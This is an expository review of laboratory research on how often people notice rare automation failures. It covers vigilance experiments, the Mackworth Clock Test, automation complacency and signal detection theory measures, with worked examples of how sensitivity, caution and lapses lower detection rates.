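# How Often People Detect Rare Automation Failures in Laboratory Experiments

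## What the experiments measure

Since the late 1940s, psychologists have run two kinds of laboratory experiments to find out how often people supervising automated equipment notice when it fails. In vigilance experiments, a person watches or listens for a long time and reports an event that seldom occurs. In automation-complacency experiments, a person backs up an automatic system that works most of the time, usually while doing another task, and has to catch its failures. The main result of both is a detection rate, the share of these events or failures that the person reports in time.

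Even when instruments do the detecting, people have to monitor automatic systems and step in when they malfunction or meet conditions their designers did not foresee. In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan described the operator's job as shifting from active to supervisory control. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter on tank crews' vigilance, people now do this work in air traffic control, nuclear power plants, factory inspection and the monitoring of hospital patients.

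The failure may be hard to notice. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) describes a five-minute breakdown of radar data processing at the Miami air traffic control center. The indicator that should have warned controllers of a frozen display failed at the same time, so their screens still looked normal.

The research grew out of a wartime problem. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, observers in British aircraft searched radar screens for German submarines. They missed more of the submarines' blips as the watch went on, despite extensive training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked for a study, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the decline in the laboratory.

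### Signals, misses and false alarms

The signal is the event that a participant has to report. In a vigilance task, it might be a slightly brighter flash in a series of ordinary flashes. In automation studies, it is usually an automation failure, when the system does not do its job and the person must notice and act. Reporting a signal within the time allowed is a hit, failing to do so is a miss, and reporting a signal when none was present is a false alarm.

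Some recorded misses are late responses. If the experimenter allows ten seconds and the participant presses the key after twelve, the experimenter records a miss, although a real operator who was two seconds late might still have acted in time. Some experimenters therefore record reaction times too. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review from Dalhousie University, cites a 1966 survey in which Buck concluded that slower reactions and fewer detections reflect the same psychological change.

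In some automation studies, each participant meets only one failure, and the detection rate is the share of participants who report it. A rate of 40% means that four in ten participants noticed the failure, but it does not show how often any one participant would notice failures.

### Two kinds of experiment

Baddeley and Colquhoun's 1969 experiment is typical of vigilance research. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the signal was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the rest. Researchers describe such tasks by their event rate and signal probability. The event rate is the number of events, both signals and non-signals, that the participant must inspect per minute, which was 30 in this experiment. The signal probability is the share of events that are signals, which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied between 2% and 36%. At 2%, a participant would see 1,800 rows in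 an hour, 36 of them signals. The participant has no other task, and researchers look mainly for a vigilance decrement, which is a fall in the detection rate or a slowing of responses as the watch goes on.

Experiments on automation complacency have participants do several tasks at once. Many use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer simulation of flight-deck work. In the usual setup, which dates from experiments in 1993, the participant steers a cursor by hand and manages fuel levels while an automatic system monitors a set of gauges and corrects any that go out of range. Occasionally the system fails to correct a gauge, and the participant has to notice the fault and press a key. Automation reliability is the percentage of malfunctions that the system handles correctly, so at 90% reliability the participant has to catch 10 of every 100 malfunctions.

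A vigilance task requires continuous attention to one monotonous source, whereas the MATB requires people to monitor gauges while doing more engaging work. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the automation studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention.

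### Complacency and automation bias

The word "complacency" came into this research from aviation, where it described a state of mind. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects confidential incident reports from pilots, controllers and others. In the definition associated with the system, complacency is self-satisfaction that can make people less watchful and that rests on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as worded in Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002). Later writers usually credit this definition to the 1976 report by Billings and colleagues, but that report does not define complacency and has only a short passage on the human problems of automation. The human-factors codes in NASA's *ASRS Coding Form* (2024) include fatigue, distraction, confusion and workload, but not complacency.

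The definition is hard to use in experiments because an experimenter cannot observe self-satisfaction, and cannot call an assumption unjustified without some standard for how much trust the system deserves. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore proposed a working definition based on behavior, in which a person monitoring an automatic system checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance visibly suffers as a result. In practice, the evidence is that people detect malfunctions less well when automation handles a task than when they do it by hand. This comparison does not establish the right amount of checking, and researchers still disagree about it.

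Automation bias means relying on an automated aid's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. It causes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the aid's wrong advice.

### Telling poor perception from caution

A detection rate does not show why someone missed a signal. The person may have been unable to tell it from ordinary events, or may have noticed something but judged the evidence too weak to report. Early vigilance researchers mostly ignored false alarms. At a 1961 symposium, the psychologist Donald Broadbent admitted that he had treated them as guesses that could be corrected for by slightly lowering the hit rate. *The vigilance decrement* recounts that his newer data did not fit that assumption, and that he turned to signal detection theory, which other vigilance researchers soon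 adopted.

In signal detection theory, every event produces some amount of evidence in the observer, such as how bright a flash seems. The amount varies even between identical events because the nervous system is noisy and attention fluctuates. Signals produce more evidence than non-signals on average, but the two ranges overlap. The observer reports a signal when the evidence exceeds a level called the response criterion. Lowering the criterion increases both hits and false alarms. People tend to set a higher criterion when they expect few signals or when a false alarm has serious consequences.

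*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the average signal lies two standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the average non-signal. The observer in the example reports anything more than half a standard deviation above the non-signal average, and so catches 93% of signals and raises a false alarm on 31% of non-signals.

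Researchers work backwards from the two rates to two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell signals from non-signals at all. The criterion, c, is the distance of the reporting threshold from the neutral point where the two curves cross, and a positive value means reluctance to report. The formulas are:

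d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about −1.645 for 5% and about +1.645 for 95%.

Suppose an observer catches 80% of signals early in a watch and raises false alarms on 5% of non-signals, but later catches only 60% of signals and raises false alarms on 2% of non-signals.

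| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(hit rate) | z(false-alarm rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 80% | 5% | 0.842 | −1.645 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| Late in the watch | 60% | 2% | 0.253 | −2.054 | 2.31 | 0.90 |

Sensitivity has fallen by less than a tenth, while the criterion has more than doubled. The change in criterion alone would have lowered the hit rate from 80% to about 63%, while the change in sensitivity alone would have lowered it to about 77%. Most of the lost detections therefore come from greater caution.

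Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual reason is a change in the inspectors' criterion for calling an item faulty. This explanation has led to remedies that would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing the faults.

The formulas for d′ assume that the evidence follows a bell curve for both signals and non-signals, with the same spread in each. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly suspect. Researchers cannot test either assumption with yes-or-no reports alone; they need participants to rate how sure they are. d′ is meant to be independent of the observer's caution, but it varies with caution when an assumption fails.

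Very low false-alarm rates, which are common in vigilance studies, cause a more practical difficulty. If a participant raises no false alarms, z for the false-alarm rate is minus infinity and d′ has no finite value. The most common correction replaces the zero rate with half a false alarm divided by the number of non-signals. A participant with no false alarms among 50 non-signals then gets a rate of 1%, and one with none among 500 gets 0.1%. If the two have the same hit rate, their d′ values differ by 0.76, about four times the change in the worked example, only because one was shown more non-signals.

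The formulas also cannot easily identify a person who has stopped looking. The Dalhousie reviewers note that an observer who looks away or daydreams makes fewer correct reports and fewer false alarms, so the figures resemble those of someone with lower sensitivity and a more cautious criterion. If the observer with 80% hits and 5% false alarms ignores the display for a quarter of the time, the rates become 60% and 3.75%. As a result, d′ drops to 2.03 and c rises to 0.76, even though the person's eyesight and readiness to report while looking have not changed.

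Researchers often cannot calculate both a false-alarm rate and an individual hit rate from automation experiments. A false-alarm rate requires a count of the occasions when a false alarm was possible. Researchers can count these when rows of disks appear every two seconds, but not when a gauge's needle moves continuously. They also cannot calculate an individual hit rate when each participant sees only one failure. Reports on such experiments therefore tend to rely on the detection rate, along with reaction times and the number of false alarms.

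### What to compare a detection rate with

Whether a detection rate is low depends on what it is compared with. Researchers use three baselines, which are performance on the same task by hand, performance on it without other tasks to do, and perfect detection. The same rate can compare very differently with each. In an invented example, participants in a flight simulation catch 50% of the gauge failures that the automation misses, while also steering and managing fuel.

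Another group does the same steering and fuel work but monitors the gauges by hand, and it catches 75% of the malfunctions. Detection is 25 points lower in the group that hands the gauges to automation. This comparison matches the working definition of complacency, but the groups also differ in how many malfunctions they have to deal with. The group working by hand has to deal with all of them, while the group with 90% reliable automation has to deal with only one in ten, and that rarity may lower detection by itself.

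Another group uses the automation but has no other duties, and it catches 95% of the failures. The failures are evidently easy enough to see, so the extra work accounts for the 45-point gap between the groups. Without this baseline, researchers might blame inattention when the signal was too faint or too brief for most people to catch.

The original participants' detection rate was 50 percentage points below perfect. This gap matters to the designer of an aircraft or a power plant, because every missed failure goes uncorrected unless something else catches it. Perfect detection is a harsher standard for judging the participants, since someone doing three tasks cannot watch the gauges all the time and will miss some failures even when dividing attention sensibly.

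## How detection falls during a watch

The Royal Air Force had to decide how long a radar operator should search before being relieved. It could not work this out from patrols, because nobody could count the submarines an operator had missed. To study the question, Norman Mackworth needed a task in which he knew when every signal appeared.

### The Clock Test

Mackworth built a device with a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like the hand of a clock. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that the pointer moved the same distance once a second, but now and then skipped a position. This double jump was the signal, and participants had to report it as soon as they noticed it. They did so by pressing a Morse key, according to *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*, a page by the software company Millisecond.

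Accounts of the signal schedule differ. Shalev gives 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, or 1% of the pointer's steps. PsyToolkit, a collection of computerized psychology experiments, gives just over half a percent, about what 12 in half an hour would produce. Both would be right if Mackworth put all the signals for each half hour into 20 minutes and none in the other ten. In a two-hour watch, a participant saw 7,200 steps, including 48 to 72 double jumps.

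Participants watched for two hours, for one hour, or for two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent within the first 30 minutes, then more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Participants who rested after the first half hour recovered completely.

The size of the decline varies between laboratories. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection falls from about 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it falls from roughly 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 minutes in the other.

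### How quickly the decline comes

The usual summary of the decline in detection comes from a 1974 article by the psychologist Warren Teichner. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, he concluded that the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Teichner explained how he reached such figures in an earlier technical report with the same title. In *Predicting Human Performance III* (1972), he collected 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. The results showed a clear pattern over time only when he grouped the studies by how well their participants did at the start. Plotting all the results together showed almost no pattern, and sorting the studies by signal rate, signal duration or event rate gave no consistent one. Few experimenters had measured initial performance properly, so he used the highest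 detection rate that each study reported in its first 30 minutes. He then fitted a curve to each group by eye and smoothed the set of curves. On average, detection fell by about ten percentage points. Half of the drop had happened by 15 minutes, nearly all by 35 and the whole of it within an hour.

This method makes the decline look more regular than it was. Taking the highest early score as the baseline creates some apparent decline, because a score that is high by luck tends to be followed by a lower one. The smoothing also assumed that every group followed the same curve. Before smoothing, the curve for the studies that started above 90% levelled off near 70%, while the studies that started between 30% and 39% showed no decline. Teichner thought his estimates of the starting level were "undoubtedly in large error". He also complained that many experimenters reported results only every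 20 or 30 minutes, which hides the period when detection changes fastest.

The ten-point average leaves out the sweep clock, a task in which a hand moves continuously and the signal is a brief pause. Detection usually fell so much more on this task that Teichner analyzed it separately, and he attributed the extra loss to the strain of following a moving target. In a 1963 experiment by Baker, detection fell a great deal over the watch when people looked for the shortest pauses, but with pauses of 0.8 seconds the loss stayed within the range that Teichner found for other tasks. Radar had prompted the research, but Teichner could find only two acceptable simulations of it, and neither showed a decline.

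Making the display more complicated can speed up the decline or remove it. In 1963, Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once and found that detection fell from the first signal onward. Adams and his associates used from 6 to 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout.

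Jane Mackworth's *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965) shows the decline in finer detail, with results for every ten minutes of an hour's watch. Her participants were housewives who sat in separate booths and watched a sweep clock on a television monitor. The hand paused 180 times in the hour. One group watched a blank clock face and had to detect pauses of 0.25 seconds. Another group had to detect shorter pauses of 0.17 seconds, with two white marks on the face to help them.

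Because the hand moved continuously, Mackworth divided the hour into slices as long as the pause and counted each slice as one opportunity for a false alarm. On the blank face, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% is about four false alarms in ten minutes.

| Minutes of watch | Detected, blank face | False alarms, blank face | Detected, two marks | False alarms, two marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 72% | 0.18% | 76% | 0.3% |
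| 10–20 | 63% | 0.13% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 20–30 | 57% | 0.11% | 69% | 0.4% |
| 30–40 | 56% | 0.14% | 62% | 0.5% |
| 40–50 | 56% | 0.26% | 59% | 0.4% |
| 50–60 | 59% | 0.16% | 58% | 0.5% |

With the blank face, almost all of the decline came in the first half hour, as in Teichner's summary, but detection was still falling after 40 minutes with the two marks.

### Worse perception or greater caution

People may report fewer signals late in a watch because their sensitivity (d′) falls or because their criterion (c) becomes stricter. Two papers published in 1963 were among the first to separate these explanations, and their conclusions differed.

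Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that their participants had become more cautious but no less sensitive. However, the participants' detection rate had not fallen during the watch, so there was no decline to explain. In 1965 they ran another experiment, in which a light flashed every 3.5 seconds and the signal was a slightly brighter flash. Participants answered yes or no to every flash and said whether they were sure. Sensitivity (d′) again did not fall.

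Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found the opposite with the sweep clock. Their participants' d′ fell during the watch, even in a forced-choice version, where the participant's caution doesn't matter. One possible objection was that their d′ values depended on an arbitrary count of non-signals, since they had allowed one response every five seconds and treated each five-second interval as a single event. Mackworth checked this in her 1965 experiment, the source of the table above, by letting participants respond at any time and calculating d′ both with slices as long as the pause and with five-second intervals. The level of d′ changed a good deal, but the decline remained. For the blank face, d′ fell by 0.4 on either calculation. For the face with two marks, it fell by 0.65 with the short slices and 0.86 with the five-second intervals.

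In 1970, John Swets and Alfred Kristofferson listed more than ten studies in which d′ stayed level during the watch and several, mostly using the sweep clock, in which it fell. Swets reviewed newer studies in 1977 and found that observers consistently became more cautious. In the studies where d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%.

Raja Parasuraman proposed a rule to explain the difference. He distinguished successive tasks, in which the observer compares each event with a remembered standard, from simultaneous tasks, in which everything needed for the judgment is present at once. He tested the rule with sounds in 1979. In the simultaneous task, participants heard bursts of noise and had to report those that contained a tone. In the successive task, they heard only the tone and had to report when it was slightly louder than usual. Events came 15 or 30 times a minute. Signals came about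 once or twice a minute and made up the same share of events at both speeds.

Hits and false alarms fell over 45 minutes in all four conditions, as they would if participants had become more cautious about reporting a signal. Only the group that did the successive task at the fast rate also lost sensitivity. Parasuraman's second experiment used pairs of flashing lights. Participants who had to notice that both lights were dimmer than usual lost sensitivity, but those who could compare one light with the other, or who had to spot a small circle inside one of them, did not.

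The rule fits most of the earlier results. Participants had to remember the usual brightness to detect Broadbent and Gregory's brighter flashes, but the flashes came only about 17 times a minute. Baddeley and Colquhoun's rows of disks came 30 times a minute, but participants could compare the disks within a row, and d′ did not fall. The explanation based on memory is less certain. *The vigilance decrement* points out that in a successive task the signal closely resembles the ordinary event, and that the brain's response to a repeated event may weaken. This would affect a slightly louder tone more than a tone hidden in noise.

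Judi See and colleagues tested the rule on a larger scale in 1995, in a meta-analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 with 138 separate conditions. For each condition, they divided the difference in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of random variation in the scores. The mean effect was 0.73 and the median 0.55. The mean is higher partly because of a few very large values, including one near 5. These effects are not falls in d′ itself, and they look larger than effects calculated from the full spread of scores because the divisor leaves out stable differences between people.

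See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in most conditions, including many that Parasuraman's rule would have excluded. The effect of event rate depended on the material. When people judged physical properties such as brightness against a remembered standard, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at 60 events a minute. With letters or digits, the predicted loss instead grew with event rate in simultaneous tasks, reaching about 0.5.

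### Near-zero false alarms and lapses

See and colleagues could only analyze the sensitivity scores that other researchers had calculated, which are unreliable when observers raise hardly any false alarms. Suppose an observer's true d′ stays at 3 while c rises from 1 in one period of the watch to 1.5 in a later one. The hit rate falls from 69% to 50%, and the false-alarm rate from 0.6% to 0.1%. If each period contains only 100 non-signals, the observer may well raise no false alarms in either. The usual correction replaces each zero rate with 0.5%. The measured d′ then falls from 3.08 to 2.58, although the observer can tell signals from non-signals as well as before.

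Thomson, Besner and Smilek made this argument in 2016 against what they called modern vigilance tasks, many of which are short and easy. They also had people watch a stream of words and report any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named common objects. For a second group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which were easy to report by mistake. When the researchers counted responses to all the words, sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups. When they counted only responses to the four-legged animals and the other creatures, they found that participants had become more cautious and that their sensitivity had not changed.

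Fraulini and colleagues published a critical reply in 2017, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson's group ignored large parts of the older literature. However, the effect also appears in other data. In 2021, Luna and colleagues gave an attention test to a large sample, some in the laboratory and some online. Sensitivity fell significantly, but only in people whose false-alarm rate was close to zero from the start.

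The choice of statistic can also make sensitivity appear to fall. Many vigilance researchers use A′, an alternative to d′ that does not assume bell curves. McCarley, Yamani and Gyles simulated observers whose true sensitivity never changed and found that A′ fell whenever they became much more or much less cautious.

A third possibility is that the observer is not attending at all. Jerison and Pickett suggested in 1963 that researchers should study the decision to look at the display. Such lapses can lower d′ and raise c by themselves, so researchers need signals of several strengths to separate them from the other two causes.

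Researchers can separate three causes of missed signals by plotting the share of "signal" responses against signal strength, which gives an S-shaped curve. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes less steep. If observers become more cautious, the curve shifts because a signal must be stronger before they report it. If their attention lapses, the curve levels off below 100% because they miss even obvious signals. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani compared curves from early and late in the task and found strong evidence for all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the method to Luna's data in 2022 and found evidence for lapses in place of the earlier evidence for a loss of sensitivity.

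Lapses could also account for some of Jane Mackworth's results. With the blank clock face, detection fell by about a fifth in the first half hour. If her participants had ignored the clock for a fifth of the time, their false alarms would have dropped from about four in ten minutes to about three, a change too small to notice. The results from her other group, which had two marks on the face, are harder to explain this way because false alarms rose from 0.3% to 0.5% while detection fell. Neither lapses nor greater caution would raise false alarms.

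*The vigilance decrement* concludes that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artifact, but that this does not justify ruling out sensitivity loss in every vigilance task. It recommends repeating the comparisons by Parasuraman and by See and colleagues with methods that avoid the artifact.

### Theories of the decline

Researchers have mostly debated three theories of why performance falls, and each fits one of these changes best. Learned expectation would make people more cautious about reporting a failure, mind-wandering would produce lapses, and depleted mental resources would reduce sensitivity.

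James Deese proposed in 1955 that observers keep a running average of how often signals have appeared and adjust to it. Craig later gave this expectation theory a more exact form. He argued that people begin by overestimating how common signals are, so they report more signals than there are. As they learn the true rate, they report less often, until the number of reports roughly equals the number of signals. His 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported this. According to Teichner, experimenters generally gave people a short practice session in which signals were much more frequent than in the test, which may explain the overestimate.

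But expectation cannot be the whole explanation. Jane Mackworth's participants were given signals at nearly the same rate in practice (ten in about three minutes) as in the test (three a minute), and their detection still fell. A change in expectation should also reduce false alarms along with hits, but her participants' false alarms did not fall consistently.

Resource theory holds that sustained watching uses up a limited mental capacity faster than the observer can restore it. Its supporters point out that detection usually declines more steeply when events come faster, and that people rate vigilance tasks as demanding and stressful. Scerbo and colleagues found in 1987 that performance was worse when events came at irregular intervals. Irregular intervals force people to keep watching, without the brief rests that regular intervals allow.

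Some older results are difficult for this theory to explain. In one version of the Clock Test, participants also waited for a telephone call. After an hour they received a message urging them to try harder, and detection rose sharply, although a message cannot replenish a depleted capacity. Adams's displays with up to 36 sources should have been exhausting but produced little decline. Also, the theory's main evidence is losses of sensitivity, some of which may be artifacts.

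According to underload theories, detection falls because the task is monotonous. The observer has too little to do, grows bored and starts thinking about something else. This explains lapses and the effect of the telephone message. It does not easily explain why people usually do worse at higher event rates, since having more to inspect should relieve the boredom. A defender could reply that adding more of the same dull events does not make a task less dull.

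Experiments on animals suggest that detection can decline without boredom in the human sense. Melrose and colleagues gave people and jumping spiders a detection task that lasted about 12 minutes. People's detection rate fell from about 80% to 70%, and the spiders' from about 57% to 40%. In a later experiment, caffeine reduced the spiders' decline. Spiders may have lapses of attention, but their decline is unlikely to come from daydreaming.

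### Watching over a partially automated car

The theories lead to different advice for designers of automation, who should give the people supervising it less to inspect if monitoring overloads them, but more to do if it bores them. Psychologists tested these alternatives with drivers of partially automated cars, which steer and maintain their speed but rely on the driver to notice hazards they cannot detect.

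In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018), participants detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as a simulated 40-minute drive went on. The same researchers then repeated the drive with 60 licensed drivers, most of them students, and varied how demanding it was. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles per hour along a straight rural road in fog, passing cars stopped at intersections that were each visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 of these cars stuck out slightly more than a foot into the lane. The automation could not detect the protruding cars, and the driver had to report them by pressing a button on the steering wheel.

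For half of the drivers, a stopped car appeared every two seconds, and for the others every four seconds. In each group, half of the drivers saw the cars alternate between the left and right sides of the road, and half could not predict the side.

Detection was higher in the first ten minutes than in any later ten-minute period, and it did not change significantly after that. Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars when the stopped cars came faster and when they could not predict the side. Between the first and last periods, detection fell most (20%) with fast, unpredictable cars and least (6%) with slow, predictable ones. The slow drives had only eight dangerous cars in each period, so a 6% decline is at most half a car per driver.

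The researchers concluded that overload causes the decline. Their result counts against the simplest version of the underload theory, which predicts better detection when there is more to inspect. But resource theory predicts a steeper decline under heavier demands, and the differences in steepness were not statistically significant. With 15 drivers in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to show them.

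The drivers also raised fewer false alarms over time and became more cautious about responding. During practice, 10% of the stopped cars were dangerous, compared with 5.33% in the drive itself, so part of the change may be the adjustment that Craig described. The researchers acknowledged this but argued that it could not explain the fall in sensitivity. However, they measured sensitivity with A′, which can fall when people only become more cautious, and about 11% of the false-alarm scores were zero. The loss of sensitivity may therefore be partly an artifact.

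The evidence on underload is also limited, because even the slow drive required a judgment every four seconds. On a real highway, a driver may go for minutes without meeting a hazard, so comparing 15 stopped cars a minute with 30 does not show how well people would detect a hazard after a long stretch of empty road. *Underload on the Road* (2021), a review from Tufts University, is about situations like this, in which the automation leaves the driver with little to do.

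## Why rarer signals are missed more often

A driver who has met no hazard for an hour may miss the next one partly because hazards have been so rare. In vigilance experiments, signals can be rare because few occur per hour (a low signal rate) or because they make up a small share of events (a low signal probability). The signal rate equals the signal probability multiplied by the event rate, which is the number of events per hour.

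An experimenter cannot change the event rate, the number of signals per hour or the signal probability without changing at least one of the other two. Suppose the experimenter doubles the event rate in a task with 36 signals an hour and a signal probability of 2%. Keeping 36 signals an hour halves the probability to 1%, while keeping the probability at 2% doubles the number of signals to 72 an hour. If people then detect a smaller share of the signals, the cause could be the higher event rate or the change that came with it.

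In laboratory tasks, signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events, and the share may be even lower in real work (Grier, 2003). In automation experiments with moving gauges, researchers can usually report only a signal rate, not the share of events that are signals.

### Separating the three quantities

By the late 1960s, researchers disagreed about which quantity affected detection. Colquhoun had argued in 1961 that performance depends on signal probability, not on signal rate alone. In 1965, Jerison, Pickett and Stenson found that people detected fewer signals when events came faster, while signal rate made little or no difference.

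In 1968, Loeb and Binford, in *Variation in performance on auditory and visual monitoring tasks*, reported an experiment that combined different event rates and signal rates. They assigned paid students to seven groups of 16. Each student spent an hour listening to bursts of noise for one that was slightly louder, and another hour watching a spot of light move round a circle for a double jump. The groups differed in how often events and signals came, and some groups had the same signal probability for different reasons:

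| Events per minute | 30 signals an hour | 60 signals an hour | 120 signals an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 event in 12 | 1 event in 6 | not tested |
| 12 | 1 event in 24 | 1 event in 12 | 1 event in 6 |
| 24 | 1 event in 48 | 1 event in 24 | not tested |

In both tasks, people detected fewer signals at faster event rates, especially at 24 events a minute. The signal rate made a significant difference only with sounds, where detection was generally lowest at 30 signals an hour.

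People also generally detected a larger share of signals when signal probability, the fraction of events that were signals, was higher. But two groups with the same signal probability did not always perform alike. When one sound in 6 or one in 24 was a signal, the group with slower events detected a larger share, although it heard only half as many signals an hour. When one in 12 was a signal, the group with faster events detected a slightly larger share. With the lights, event rate made no reliable difference to detection when signal probability was equal.

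Loeb and Binford concluded that event rate matters more than signal rate, and that signal probability affects performance but does not fully determine it. They called for larger experiments because the irregular results from seven groups of 16 were hard to interpret. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites their work and two other experiments as evidence that a higher event rate reduces detection even when signal probability stays the same. It describes event rate as probably the physical feature of a task that most influences vigilance.

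People also take longer to report rare signals. Alluisi and his coworkers used information theory to measure observers' uncertainty about when the next signal would come, and found that response times rose linearly with that uncertainty. On the same task, people respond faster and more accurately when signals come at regular rather than irregular intervals, because regular signals are easier to anticipate.

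Expectations also affect where people look. When signals are more likely in some parts of a display, people favor those parts. They may therefore miss a failure in a part where failures are rare, even if failures are fairly common across the display as a whole.

### Signal probability from 2% to 36%

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) ran the best-known test of signal probability alone in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*. They gave five separate groups their disk task for 40 minutes, with signals making up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows. People in the 2% group saw 24 signals in the session, and those in the 36% group saw 432.

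Baddeley and Colquhoun found that when signals were more probable, people detected a higher percentage of them but also gave more false alarms. False alarms would not have risen if frequent signals had only made people better at seeing the larger disk that served as the signal. The researchers concluded that signal probability changed the response criterion and had little effect on sensitivity.

*The vigilance decrement* plots the criterion, a measure of how cautious people were about reporting a signal, for all five groups across the session. People were most cautious when signals were rarest, and they became somewhat more cautious over time, particularly in the groups with few signals. The review's text incorrectly describes caution as rising as signals became more common, but its graph agrees with the original abstract.

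The experiment held the event rate constant, so the groups with a higher signal probability also saw more signals per hour. It therefore cannot separate the effect of signal probability from the effect of signals per hour. It does rule out event rate as the cause of the difference between groups, an explanation that Loeb and Binford's results would otherwise suggest.

*Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement* (2025), a conference abstract, describes a narrower comparison. Fifty-six people watched a stream of gray images. Most appeared for 0.8 seconds, and the task was to respond to those that stayed for 1.2 seconds, which made up 10%, 15% or 20% of the stream. People responded more often when the longer images were more common, but that alone is weak evidence of how cautious they were, because there were also more images to respond to. Over time, people detected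 a smaller share of the longer images, became worse at telling them from the shorter ones, and became more cautious about responding.

### Expectations carried over from training

People start a watch with expectations about how common signals will be. In experiments published in 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley varied signal frequency in both the practice session and the test. According to Loeb and Binford, the effect in the 1964 experiment was mainly on the average level of detection, which depended heavily on the signal frequency people had learned to expect in practice.

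Later experimenters found the same pattern. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites five studies, including both of Colquhoun and Baddeley's, in which people who trained with frequent signals did better than people who trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. The size of this training effect depends on how fast events come.

Carry-over from practice makes detection rates from short experiments hard to interpret. Participants who practice with a signal in one of every five events, and are then tested with one in fifty, may start the test much more ready to report a signal than a worker who has known for years that failures are rare. Their early detection rate would then overestimate the worker's.

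### What an error-minimizing observer would do

Becoming more cautious when signals are rare can be reasonable. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate the criterion that produces the fewest errors.

The calculation starts from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting a given amount of evidence from a signal, divided by the probability of getting it from a non-signal. A likelihood ratio of 10 means that the evidence is ten times as likely to come from a signal. To find out whether a signal is actually present, the observer must combine this ratio with how common signals are:

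odds of a signal after looking = likelihood ratio × P(signal) / P(non-signal)

If signals make up 1% of events, the odds that an event is a signal are 1 to 99 before the observer looks at it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds only to 10 to 99, so the event is still far more likely to be a non-signal. An observer who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should report a signal only when the odds are better than even, which requires a likelihood ratio above 99.

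When the errors have different costs, the observer should report an event if the expected cost of staying silent is greater than the expected cost of reporting. The best cut-off, usually written β, is then:

β = P(non-signal) / P(signal) × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

Here the cost of an error means how much worse it is than the correct response to the same event. If the evidence follows two bell curves with equal spread, the cut-off converts into the criterion c used earlier by a simple formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

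c = ln(β) / d′

Suppose that d′ is 2 and that misses and false alarms are equally bad. If half of the events are signals, β is 1 and c is 0, so the best threshold lies midway between the average signal and the average non-signal. The observer detects 84% of signals and raises false alarms on 16% of non-signals. If only 1% of events are signals, β is 99 and c is 2.30. The threshold now lies above the average signal, and the observer detects only about 10% of signals. The table adds the five signal probabilities that Baddeley and Colquhoun used, but its figures describe an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, not their participants' results.

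| Signal probability | Best criterion (c) | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 36% | 0.29 | 76% | 10% |
| 24% | 0.58 | 66% | 6% |
| 18% | 0.76 | 60% | 4% |
| 6% | 1.38 | 35% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 1.95 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The observer's ability to see the signal is the same in every row. Detection falls from 84% to 10% only because the observer needs stronger evidence to believe that something rare has happened.

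Among 1,000 events with ten signals, the ideal observer misses about nine signals and raises about half a false alarm on average, between nine and ten errors in all. An observer who kept the neutral criterion would miss fewer than two signals but raise about 157 false alarms. Someone who never reported anything would make exactly ten errors, almost as few as the ideal observer.

Few supervisors of automation would accept that result, because missing a failure is usually much worse than checking a gauge unnecessarily. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, that cancels the 99-to-1 ratio of non-signals to signals, and β returns to 1. The observer should then use the neutral criterion again and would detect 84% of the signals.

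Under that policy, an observer would make about 165 reports per 1,000 events at a signal probability of 1%, and only about eight would be correct. The calculation holds only if each report causes little disruption. If every report stops a production line or sends a controller to investigate, false alarms are more disruptive and the best cut-off is higher.

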